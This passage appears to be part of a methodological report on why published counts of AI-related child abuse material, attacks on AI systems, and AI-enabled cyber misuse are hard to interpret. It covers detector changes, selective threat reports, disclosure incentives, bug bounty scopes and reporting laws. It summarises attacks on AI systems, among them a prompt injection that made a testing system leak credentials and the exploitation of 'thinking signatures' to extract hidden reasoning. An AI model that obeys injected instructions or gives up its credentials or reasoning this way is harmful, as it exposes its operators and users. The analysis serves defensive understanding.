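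The other half includes a serious problem. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports, across three of the categories, of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material. The correction to the story therefore went too far as well. In January 2026 the head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes", which Pfefferkorn and Techdirt took as good news. The remark may have referred only to reports about training data, but NCMEC later counted more than 12,000 of those from companies other than Amazon.

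The sixfold increase may be too low because it excludes Amazon's reports from 2025 but not from 2024. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them were among that year's 67,000, the other companies' reports rose from about 36,000 to 400,000, or elevenfold. A comparison starting in 2023 is even less reliable, because NCMEC added the option of marking files as AI-generated only in October of that year. Childlight, a child-safety institute, used the 400,000 figure to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% from 2023 to 2025. It correctly left Amazon out, but companies didn't have the marking option for most of 2023. EconoTimes notes that Childlight itself cautions that the way companies file reports can be mistaken for a surge in AI-made abuse images.

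Whichever multiple is right, it measures reports, and reports from a single company can grow much faster than that. Varner (2025), in *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, found that OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. OpenAI attributed the increase to investment in its capacity to review and act on reports, more products that accepted image uploads, and more users. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled in a year, so reports per user rose about twentyfold. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much of that rise came from extra reviewers, image uploads or users behaving worse.

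xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) relates that more than 90% of them at first contained too little user information for police to act on, and that xAI later resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. If NCMEC counted the resubmissions as new reports, some cases appear twice in the total. A few companies carry great weight in these figures anyway. Just over 300 of the 2,000 registered companies sent NCMEC any report in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the tipline's 21.3 million reports on all subjects.

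The checkbox also misses cases. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. The staff's figure is better evidence that there is a lot of this material, because it comes from people who looked at the files. But it is a three-year total, so it does not show a yearly trend.

Figures from Britain support the view that some of the rise is real. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a non-profit hotline that investigates abuse images, does not depend on the American form. It reported finding more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512. The IWF's total also depends on how hard its analysts look and how many tips they receive. But two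 organisations with different methods both recorded increases, and it would take separate changes in detection to produce both without a real rise. AI-related abuse probably grew, but the American reports don't establish that it grew sixfold, and they can't show how much more often the average user of an AI system attempts it.

A year after the first headlines, the definition of a "generative AI nexus" was still unsettled. In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define the term as it applies to reports, and to give separate yearly numbers for chatbot conversations, AI-made images and reports from the public.

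### What companies would have to publish

The Amazon case became clear only when a company disclosed how many items it had flagged and how many of those flags were correct. If companies routinely published these figures, outsiders could correct counts of attacks on AI systems.

A company should give each detector a version label and list the dates when it changed the software, the threshold or the rule about human review. Without those dates, a reader can't tell whether a jump in detections in March came from a change in attacks or from an update. The company should also say which products, accounts and sessions each detector covers. If monitoring expands from 40% of sessions to 80%, the number of detections will roughly double with no change in attacks.

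Each version then needs its error rates and an account of how the company measured them. Any company that reviews its flags already has the share that reviewers confirmed. Estimating all attacks from confirmed flags also requires the sensitivity, with an uncertainty range. A company could run the old and new detectors on the same traffic for a month and publish both counts. In the earlier example, the old detector would flag 1,599 accounts and the new one 1,000, which suggests multiplying the older counts by 0.63 to make them comparable. The multiplier works only while attackers remain equally common. If the number of malicious accounts doubled, the old detector would flag about 2,200 accounts and the new one about 1,900, and the right multiplier would be 0.86. Error rates avoid that problem because they do not depend on how common attackers are.

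Attackers could also use some of this information, particularly a list of unmonitored products. A company could reduce this risk by publishing coverage as percentages and releasing version dates a few months late, which would still be soon enough to study yearly trends.

OpenAI says it made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, up 69% on the same period a year earlier. Its notes on the 2025 figures explain that several reports may concern the same user or file and that supplementary reports count towards the total, so the total is not a count of offenders. OpenAI gives no error rates or dates of any changes in detection with either total. Amazon has published more about its training-data scan. It gives the number of flags and the number its staff confirmed, and says it changed its detection process in 2026. To judge how that change affected the count, readers would also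 need the exact number of items scanned, the date of the change and some estimate of what the scan misses.

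## How AI companies choose the cases they publish

Companies that file CyberTipline reports at least aim to include every case the law requires them to report. AI companies' threat reports are not meant to be complete, and investigators write up only a few of the many accounts they ban. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, staff find suspicious activity through detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. They investigate it, ban the accounts, and share what they learned "when relevant", but the page gives no rule for deciding what is relevant.

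### Three report series

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish threat reports, but the three series are hard to compare because they draw on different sources. Anthropic describes activity on Claude, and OpenAI likewise reports on its own platform. The table uses OpenAI's October 2025 report. The November 2026 issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, written by the company's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), covers misuse of Google's model Gemini and of other companies' AI tools. Google can look beyond its own products because it owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. The May 2026 issue drew on Mandiant's cases, Gemini and the group's own research.

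| | Anthropic, September 2026 | Google, November 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 2025 to August 2026 | Recent months (issues appear about once a quarter) | Running total since February 2024 |
| What gets in | The "most notable and novel" activity found on Claude | Misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools | Networks that OpenAI shut down and chose to describe |
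| Number of cases | 43, on one way of counting | At least three AI-driven attack tools | More than 40 networks |
| Total found, published or not | Not given | No figure for organisations breached with the main tool | Not given |
| Trend claim | One person can now run attacks that needed a team a year ago | "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" | Attackers mostly add AI to old methods to work faster |

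The 43 Anthropic cases consist of five cyber operations, nine influence campaigns, ten surveillance operations, six weapons projects, five biology projects, one scam and seven Chinese AI labs accused of copying Claude. But some entries cover more than one operation. The entry on Russian state media, for example, covers four people running separate operations. Splitting every such entry raises the count to 51.

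Most of the published cases are misuse. The clear attacks on AI systems are the seven copying campaigns and a few of the cyber cases, in which criminals stole other customers' access keys or planted instructions for an AI system to follow.

The mix of subjects reflects what Anthropic's staff chose to write about, so the fact that only one of the 43 cases is a scam doesn't mean that fraud makes up 2% of the misuse of Claude. The scam was a network of more than 20 dating apps whose AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It involved no new technique, and Anthropic emphasizes its scale instead.

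Choosing cases for novelty can reverse the apparent trend. A company is most likely to report a technique when one attacker has just invented it. By the time a hundred attackers use it, it is no longer novel, and a reader who counted its appearances in reports would think it had died out.

Anthropic gives one figure that comes closer to a proper count. Its staff reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 distinct biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the review covered a defined group of users over a fixed period, Anthropic could repeat it every year under the same rules to obtain a trend.

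Anthropic does give numbers for the copying campaigns, but they cover different periods. It attributes over 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Moonshot's total is almost twice as large, but DeepSeek sent more exchanges per day, about 860,000 compared with Moonshot's 250,000 or so, if the Moonshot figure covers all three months.

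The gaps between reports vary too. Anthropic lists earlier threat reports from March, August and November 2025, and the next came ten months later, in September 2026. The Associated Press story carried by WDBO called the September report the third since March 2025, but it is the fourth on Anthropic's list. The count depends on whether one includes the November 2025 report, which dealt with a single espionage campaign.

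The series also overlap. Anthropic's staff found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told them about people returning to its platform. If OpenAI publishes the case as well, anyone who adds the two series together will count it twice.

### Google's rising stages

Google's reports appear more regularly, and their headlines have become more alarming. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", because attackers had begun to use malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February 2026 issue described attackers "increasingly" using AI in the last quarter of 2025, and the May issue described a move to "industrial-scale" use. SecurityBrief Asia summarised the September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, as an incremental shift and not a sudden jump. Ten weeks after that report, Google announced that the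 activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that the threshold was "Stage 5", which Google's analysts said the threat had reached and in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. One good example of such an attack is enough to reach the stage. The scale therefore reflects the most advanced attack Google has found so far. That level can rise but never fall, and it will rise sooner if more people are looking for attacks.

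The stage Google reports may also go up later than it should. A year before Google announced the Stage 5 threshold in November 2026, Anthropic had described an espionage campaign in which the attacker got Claude Code to scout targets, break in and steal data, with a human stepping in at a few key moments. That sounds like Stage 5 as The Hill describes it. If so, attackers had already crossed the threshold on another company's platform.

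The main new case in Google's November report was a tool called exploit_agent. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, explains that it read software updates, worked out which flaw each one fixed, and built attacks on computers whose owners had not yet installed the update. Google's researchers found the tool, along with data stolen from victims, on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Google (2026) used the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* but did not disclose how many organisations the operator had breached. A more careful operator would not have left the server open, and the researchers might not have found the tool.

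John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in Google's statement that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed flaws "with much greater speed and scale". There is some evidence of speed. According to CyberInsider, Google's September issue described an attacker who built and launched a large credential theft in under six hours, and Anthropic reports break-ins that took two or three hours. These cases show how fast an attack can be, but a handful of case studies can't measure scale, which depends on the total number of attacks.

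### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is closer to a dataset. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study is about misuse, but a company that published trends in attacks on its own AI system would face the same selection problems.

Automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts that Anthropic banned for this reason, and the researchers kept the 832 with enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the attack techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This is a public catalogue of attack techniques, grouped under 14 "tactics", or aims, such as getting into a network or hiding from its defenders. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, or about 17 observations per account.

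Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, with 560 (67%) using it to write malware and 84% using it to evade defences in some way. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. In the September case studies, by contrast, Anthropic says that most of the cyber operations used AI to carry out or direct the attack. Both can be true, because investigators chose the September cases for being unusual.

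Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which combines the threat posed by the person behind the account, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. The score is based on the account's activity on Claude's chat, coding and programming interfaces, the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, and intelligence from inside and outside the company. It places each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

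Traditional risk formulas multiply the components, but Guru and colleagues add them. If someone writes working malware but has no known victim, the impact is zero, so multiplying would give a risk of zero, while adding keeps the account visible. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate. As they point out, it also means the score measures how worrying a case looks, not how likely the attack is to succeed. An account's score will usually go up if investigators learn more about it, such as the name of a victim.

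The result that attracted attention was the rise in the share of accounts scoring medium or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this roughly 1.7-fold rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

Other measures barely changed. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. Risk scores were statistically indistinguishable among accounts that used only chat, only the programming interface or only coding tools.

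### Testing the rise

Chance does not explain the 22.6-percentage-point rise in the share, because with 416 accounts in each half, chance would seldom move the share by more than about 7 points. Selection could explain the rise, and the odds formula shows how strong the selection would have to be.

In the first half, 33.5% of accounts were riskier (medium or higher) and 66.5% were low-risk, so the odds of an account being riskier were 0.335 ÷ 0.665 = 0.50. In the second half, they were 0.561 ÷ 0.439 = 1.28, about 2.5 times as high. If the relative chance of inclusion (a riskier account's chance of getting into the study divided by a low-risk account's) also grew about 2.5 times, that would produce the whole shift without any change in attackers.

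Suppose that 400 riskier and 800 low-risk accounts misuse Claude in each half of the year.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier accounts that exist | 400 | 400 |
| Chance that a riskier account gets into the study | 30% | 75% |
| Low-risk accounts that exist | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that a low-risk account gets into the study | 30% | 30% |
| Accounts in the study | 120 riskier, 240 low-risk | 300 riskier, 240 low-risk |
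| Riskier share | 33% | 56% |

A 2.5-fold change can come from smaller changes at successive filters, because they multiply. An account entered the study only if a detector or a person flagged it, an investigation led to a ban, and the record was detailed enough. A 36% rise in the relative chance of passing each of these three steps would produce the whole change.

Selection might also explain only part of the rise. If the relative chance grew by half, the true odds still went up by about 70%. The relative chance could also have fallen, for instance because Anthropic got better at catching minor offenders, in which case the true increase was larger than the published one.

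#### What could have changed

Better detection is the most obvious possible explanation for the increase. Anthropic says that it uses each case to improve its safeguards, and the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025 fell in the second half of the study. Investigators would naturally look for similar cases afterward. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase", but they don't estimate by how much.

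Coding agents may also have left richer records. When someone has Claude Code search a compromised network, the record includes the commands and their results, while a chatbot conversation about how to search it contains only questions and answers. The commands and results make it much easier to establish what happened and how bad it was. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, so its share of the accounts probably grew during the study, but the 80% figure covers the whole year and there is no separate figure for each half.

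Two findings in the study count against richer records as the explanation. If records had become much richer, investigators should have found more techniques per account, but the median stayed at 16. Accounts that used coding tools should also have scored higher than chat accounts, and they did not. Neither finding is decisive, because the researchers had already removed accounts with thin records, so the remaining chat accounts may not be representative of chat accounts in general. I still think richer records are a less likely explanation than better detection.

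The risk score may have drifted because its inputs include the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which the company updates. If an update made the classifiers better at recognising harmful activity, the same behaviour would score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. Adding just under 6 points to every score would be enough to raise the share of riskier accounts from 33.5% to 56.1%, if the scores form a bell curve with about two-thirds of accounts within 10 points of the average. Guru and colleagues don't say whether one version of the classifiers scored all 832 accounts.

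#### The evidence that the change is real

Guru and colleagues argue that attackers did change, because the techniques changed. From the first half to the second, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a network) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. Attackers who look for accounts inside a network have usually broken into it already, so the pattern fits a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

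Better detection would explain the rise in account discovery and the fall in phishing equally well. These figures come from the same 832 accounts, and they would have changed in the same way if Anthropic had become better at finding people who operate inside networks.

The shifts also look small beside the rise they are meant to support. If each half contained 416 accounts, the rise amounts to about 94 extra riskier accounts in the second half. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, but only 54 accounts used Claude for it all year. Even if all 54 were in the second half, they would leave about 40 of the extra accounts unexplained.

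Some of the rise is probably real. Models improved during the year, and Google, which has other sources, also describes attackers handing more of the work to AI. But the published figures don't show whether the real change was large or small. Anthropic could narrow the range by rescoring all the accounts with one version of its classifiers, and by reporting the riskier share separately for accounts found through outside tips, which depend less on its own detectors.

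A repeat of the study would be harder to interpret because Anthropic has since expanded its detection to catch the techniques associated with high scores. The next set of banned accounts should therefore contain more high scorers, even if attackers' behavior has not changed.

### Whether the number of attackers is growing

Anthropic also claims, in its first key finding, that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The figure given under that heading is the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts that were riskier, and a share can rise while the number of accounts falls. If 520 of the 832 accounts came from the first half and 312 from the second, each half contained about 175 riskier accounts, and the total number of accounts fell by 40%. Guru and colleagues don't give the actual split.

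The split between the two halves would not establish a trend anyway, because the researchers chose the accounts for their detail. Measuring a trend would require the total number of accounts banned for cyber activity in each half, along with the number of users and any changes in detection.

Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one person can use many accounts. The September report describes someone in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to publish fake news. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Faster banning can therefore increase the number of banned accounts even if the number of attackers stays the same. The number of attackers may well have grown, since far more people now use these systems, but Guru and colleagues don't measure it.

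Some of the results also appear in the 2026 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Anthropic supplied 11 months of data for that report and added a twelfth for its own publication. The results in both come from one set of accounts, so Verizon's report does not independently confirm Anthropic's findings.

### What the reports do establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a technique exists. The September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The system revealed its stored credentials, including working keys to several AI providers' models, and the attacker used those keys to continue the attack at the victim's expense. The same person then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Other companies now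 know that an attacker can use a company's own testing system to steal its credentials, regardless of how Anthropic chose this case.

The reports also explain how attacks work in enough detail for others to defend against them. Claude does not show users its full reasoning. It returns a coded reference, called a "thinking signature", which lets the system look up the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text, which they could use to train their own models. Any developer with a similar design can check for this weakness without knowing how common the attack is.

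Case reports can also give minimum counts. Anthropic saw two unrelated groups using public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, and Google found a tool based on PentAGI scanning organisations across Asia. Because the companies have different sources, their findings are much stronger evidence that criminals use such frameworks than two findings from one company would be. The count is still a minimum, and it could rise next year merely because investigators had more time.

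Finally, a report can show that a technique was in use by a certain date. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believed someone had built with AI. If Google is right, the first such exploit was built by then, and possibly much earlier.

A trend analysis should use the date of the activity, where the company gives one. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards. One was a network of about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency. The network had registered its web addresses in mid-2025, and investigators saw its sites publish nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, a year before the report came out.

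## Why organisations report, delay or stay silent

An AI company loses little by describing an attacker it has caught and banned, but more by describing one who got through. Most organisations that use AI systems publish no threat reports. If a malicious email takes over a law firm's AI assistant, for example, the firm alone decides whether anyone outside hears of it. Together, such decisions determine what share of incidents passes the disclosure filter.

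### Weighing disclosure

An organisation that publishes details of an attack can show customers that it is watching for threats. A security vendor may also sell more software, and an AI developer gains evidence for the policies it wants from governments. Other defenders learn what to block. But customers may sue or leave, criminals may copy the method, and regulators may start asking questions. Because other defenders get much of the benefit while the publisher bears nearly all of the risk, organisations will tend to publish less than would be best for everyone.

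Silence is risky too, because the attack may come out anyway. Call the gains from publishing G and the costs C. Let q be the chance that a hidden attack becomes known, in which case the organisation pays C plus an extra penalty F for having hidden it. Publishing is worth G − C and silence is worth −q(C + F), so an organisation that considers only its own interests publishes when:

G + qF > (1 − q)C

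Suppose publishing an incident would bring an organisation $1 million in gains and $5 million in costs, and the penalty for being caught hiding it is $10 million. The costs count against publishing only if the incident would otherwise stay hidden. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the gains plus the expected penalty avoided come to $2 million and the expected costs to $4.5 million, so the organisation stays silent. If the chance is 50%, the figures are $6 million and $2.5 million, so it publishes. The switch comes at about 27%. Cline's makers probably faced a chance of exposure well above any such threshold.

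Few organisations do this calculation explicitly, but the incentive still skews the public record towards attacks that outsiders could have found anyway. It can also make the number of published incidents rise even if attackers do nothing new. If more researchers start checking public code, and the chance of exposure rises from 20% to 30%, a company with these costs switches from silence to publication.

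Delaying a report is often responsible, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed shows criminals how to exploit it. That is why Adnan Khan gave Cline more than five weeks before publishing the weakness in its bug-sorting system. Investigations and police requests also delay reports. These delays lower the count for the most recent months, because some attacks are not public yet. If organisations then start publishing faster, recent attacks are counted sooner and the count appears to rise.

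### Who reports which attacks

In this table, over-reporting means that a kind of attack makes up a larger share of an actor's publications than of the attacks the actor knows about, which can happen without anyone lying. The entries are inferred from incentives, not measured.

| Who finds the attack | Likely to over-report | Likely to under-report |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Attacks by foreign states and rival labs that its staff stopped | Break-ins to its own systems, and jailbreaks that still work |
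| Security vendor | New or alarming techniques that its product detects | Attacks that its product misses, and attacks on people who can't afford it |
| Victim firm | Attacks it can blame on a supplier | Most others, especially when outsiders could see nothing |

Researchers have studied these incentives for longer in ordinary cybersecurity. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examines public threat reports from security companies and independent research centres, and uses three case studies to compare how they covered attacks on civil society (activists, journalists and non-profits). The companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected civil society, which can seldom pay for expensive protection. The same bias probably affects reporting of attacks on AI systems. A bank whose AI agent reads a document containing malicious instructions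 may have a vendor monitoring its traffic, but a human-rights group using the same agent usually does not.

*Estimating the Size of the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) uses differences between American states' notification laws to study unreported data breaches. The idea is that firms in different states face much the same attackers, so if one state records far more breaches than its size and industries would suggest, its law may be leading firms to report more of them.

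It is hard to make firms report breaches. In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2016) built a mathematical model of a regulator and firms that would rather not report. The regulator can audit firms and fine those that failed to report a breach, but an audit can't tell whether a firm hid the breach or never noticed it. A fine large enough to deter hiding therefore also punishes firms that didn't know about the breach. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses, Laube and Böhme found that it may be difficult to set the fine at a level where the law does more good than harm. This problem is worse for AI systems, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary answer.

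### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Commercial incentives can lead organisations to inflate figures as well as hide them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to attackers who use AI, where ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper came from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security.

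The percentage is 2,272 out of 2,811 events. Siegel and colleagues list eight criminal groups as AI-enabled, from LockBit with 815 events to FunkSec with 74, and their events total exactly 2,272. They therefore counted every attack by a listed group as AI-enabled, whether or not that attack used AI. Under this method, one LockBit member using a chatbot once to polish an email would be enough to count all 815 LockBit events as AI-enabled.

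The evidence for the labels is thin. For LockBit, the list cites a US government advisory about the group. For Akira, with 314 events, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the year after the study period. Only the citation for FunkSec, which accounts for 2.6% of the events, has a title that describes a group as powered by AI, and that title includes the word "alleged".

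The result also depends heavily on the treatment of one group. Without LockBit, the share falls from 81% to 52%. The analysis attributes the events to "AI-enabled" groups, but the summary makes the stronger claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The paper also calls the result a surge, although it gives only one percentage, for 2023 and 2024 combined, and no earlier figure for comparison.

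Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, one as a co-founder. Techzine reports that the company funded the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. A security company gains when executives believe that AI is behind most attacks, so nobody involved had much reason to question a high number, though this doesn't prove that anyone distorted the figures.

Outside researchers questioned the claim after an MIT Sloan blog post had carried it to the press. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the listed groups, objected that the claim was untrue and that the paper gave no evidence that the groups used AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont also pointed out that the paper treated Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. MIT Sloan took the paper down, left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews",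 and gave the blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel promised a revised version and said that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", although the paper had already given a measurement to two decimal places.

AI use in ransomware may well be increasing. But a later study that looked for evidence of AI in each attack might find it in 10% of them, and a chart that joined this figure to the earlier study's much higher one would show a steep fall.

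### What outsiders are invited to report

The rules of bug bounty programmes, such as those on HackerOne, list which flaws are "in scope". A researcher who wants to be paid, or to avoid a legal threat, has reason to keep to that list.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the reporting rules of 264 companies that make AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. They then counted how often the rules accept or exclude each kind of AI flaw.

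| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying or stealing the model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report a 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection, but that is 10 of 14 mentions in a sample of 264 companies. A researcher who finds a prompt injection can't tell from the rules of most of these companies whether they want it reported.

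Companies have mostly reasonable grounds for these bug bounty exclusions. Google explains in its rules that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely, and OpenAI writes that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". Paying for every example of a flaw that nobody can fix would be expensive and would teach the company little, so Google sends some of these reports to a separate abuse programme. But the exclusions mean that bounty reports will include many prompt injections and few jailbreaks, even if attackers use jailbreaks far more often.

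The rules also change, which matters more for trends than what they contain in any one year. Piao and colleagues used archived web pages to date 205 AI-related changes by 46 companies. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Asana accepted prompt injection in 2020. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024. The 2024 changes included fifteen cases of a company accepting AI flaws for the first time. More than 15 companies changed their rules in the first eight months of 2025.

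HackerOne announced a 540% rise in prompt-injection reports in 2025, just after many companies had started inviting such reports. Its figure for the growth in AI programmes accounts for part of this effect, but existing programmes can also attract more reports by widening their rules or raising their rewards. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity. To separate the effect of more flaws from that of more invitations, an analyst could use archived rules to find programmes whose scope and prices stayed the same, and count only their reports.

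### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They face legal liability for misleading statements. Filings might therefore provide a check on voluntary reports.

*Whose Risks Count?* compares AI incidents with what companies disclose in their filings. It uses 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into 24 kinds of risk, and researchers checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, the study had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not mention that kind of risk in either filing. The company reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

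Filings covered 67% of system failures, a group that includes attacks on AI systems as well as errors and breakdowns, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The 67% is generous, because a general warning about the right kind of risk counts as coverage. For example, Meta warned in its January 2026 filing that "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" might occur. The researchers note that Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

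Companies have reason to add general warnings to their filings and leave out specific events. A general warning protects a company against the complaint that it hid a risk, while a description of an attack gives material to anyone who wants to sue. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The share of incidents whose kind of risk was missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The steep rise in mentions of AI risk mainly reflects lawyers' decisions to include them.

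Cyber warnings in company filings followed the same pattern. Earlier studies found that companies with more of these warnings were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance on cyber risk in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure, and the link with later breaches weakened.

Filings also leave out most incidents, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involve no company registered with the SEC. The sample excludes OpenAI because it was private, but OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. If OpenAI or another private developer goes public, its warnings will appear in filings all at once.

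### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting should in principle remove the choice. The main rules for AI differ in who must report and when.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Start | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | No publication required |
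| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No publication required |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
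| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The European Parliament voted for the postponement in June 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, describes the resulting regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks they only give Brussels more time. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, so few reports under it are likely before the rules for those systems take effect. The duty on general-purpose models was not postponed, and the EU's AI Office can enforce it from August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

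#### Which attacks qualify

Most attacks on AI systems fall outside all four rules. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
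- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The campaigns to copy Claude, for example, did not involve deaths, model weights or loss of control, so the definition does not obviously cover them.

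New York nearly had a wider rule. According to National Law Review's summary, its original text listed the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failures of security controls, and did not require that anyone be hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that this text did tie incidents to a threshold of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Even so, a theft of weights that hurt nobody might have been reportable because of the harm the thief could cause later. The legislature then repealed that text and adopted California's definition.

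The closest thing to a duty to report attacks themselves is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Developers who sign it commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of weights, within five days.

California's rule also depends on how much computation went into training a model. The law requires reports only for frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and encourages them for smaller models. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic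 has recommended lowering it to 10^25 since June. EU law already presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most powerful class once its training passes 10^25 operations, so a company can be required to report on a model in the EU but not in California.

#### Whether companies will comply

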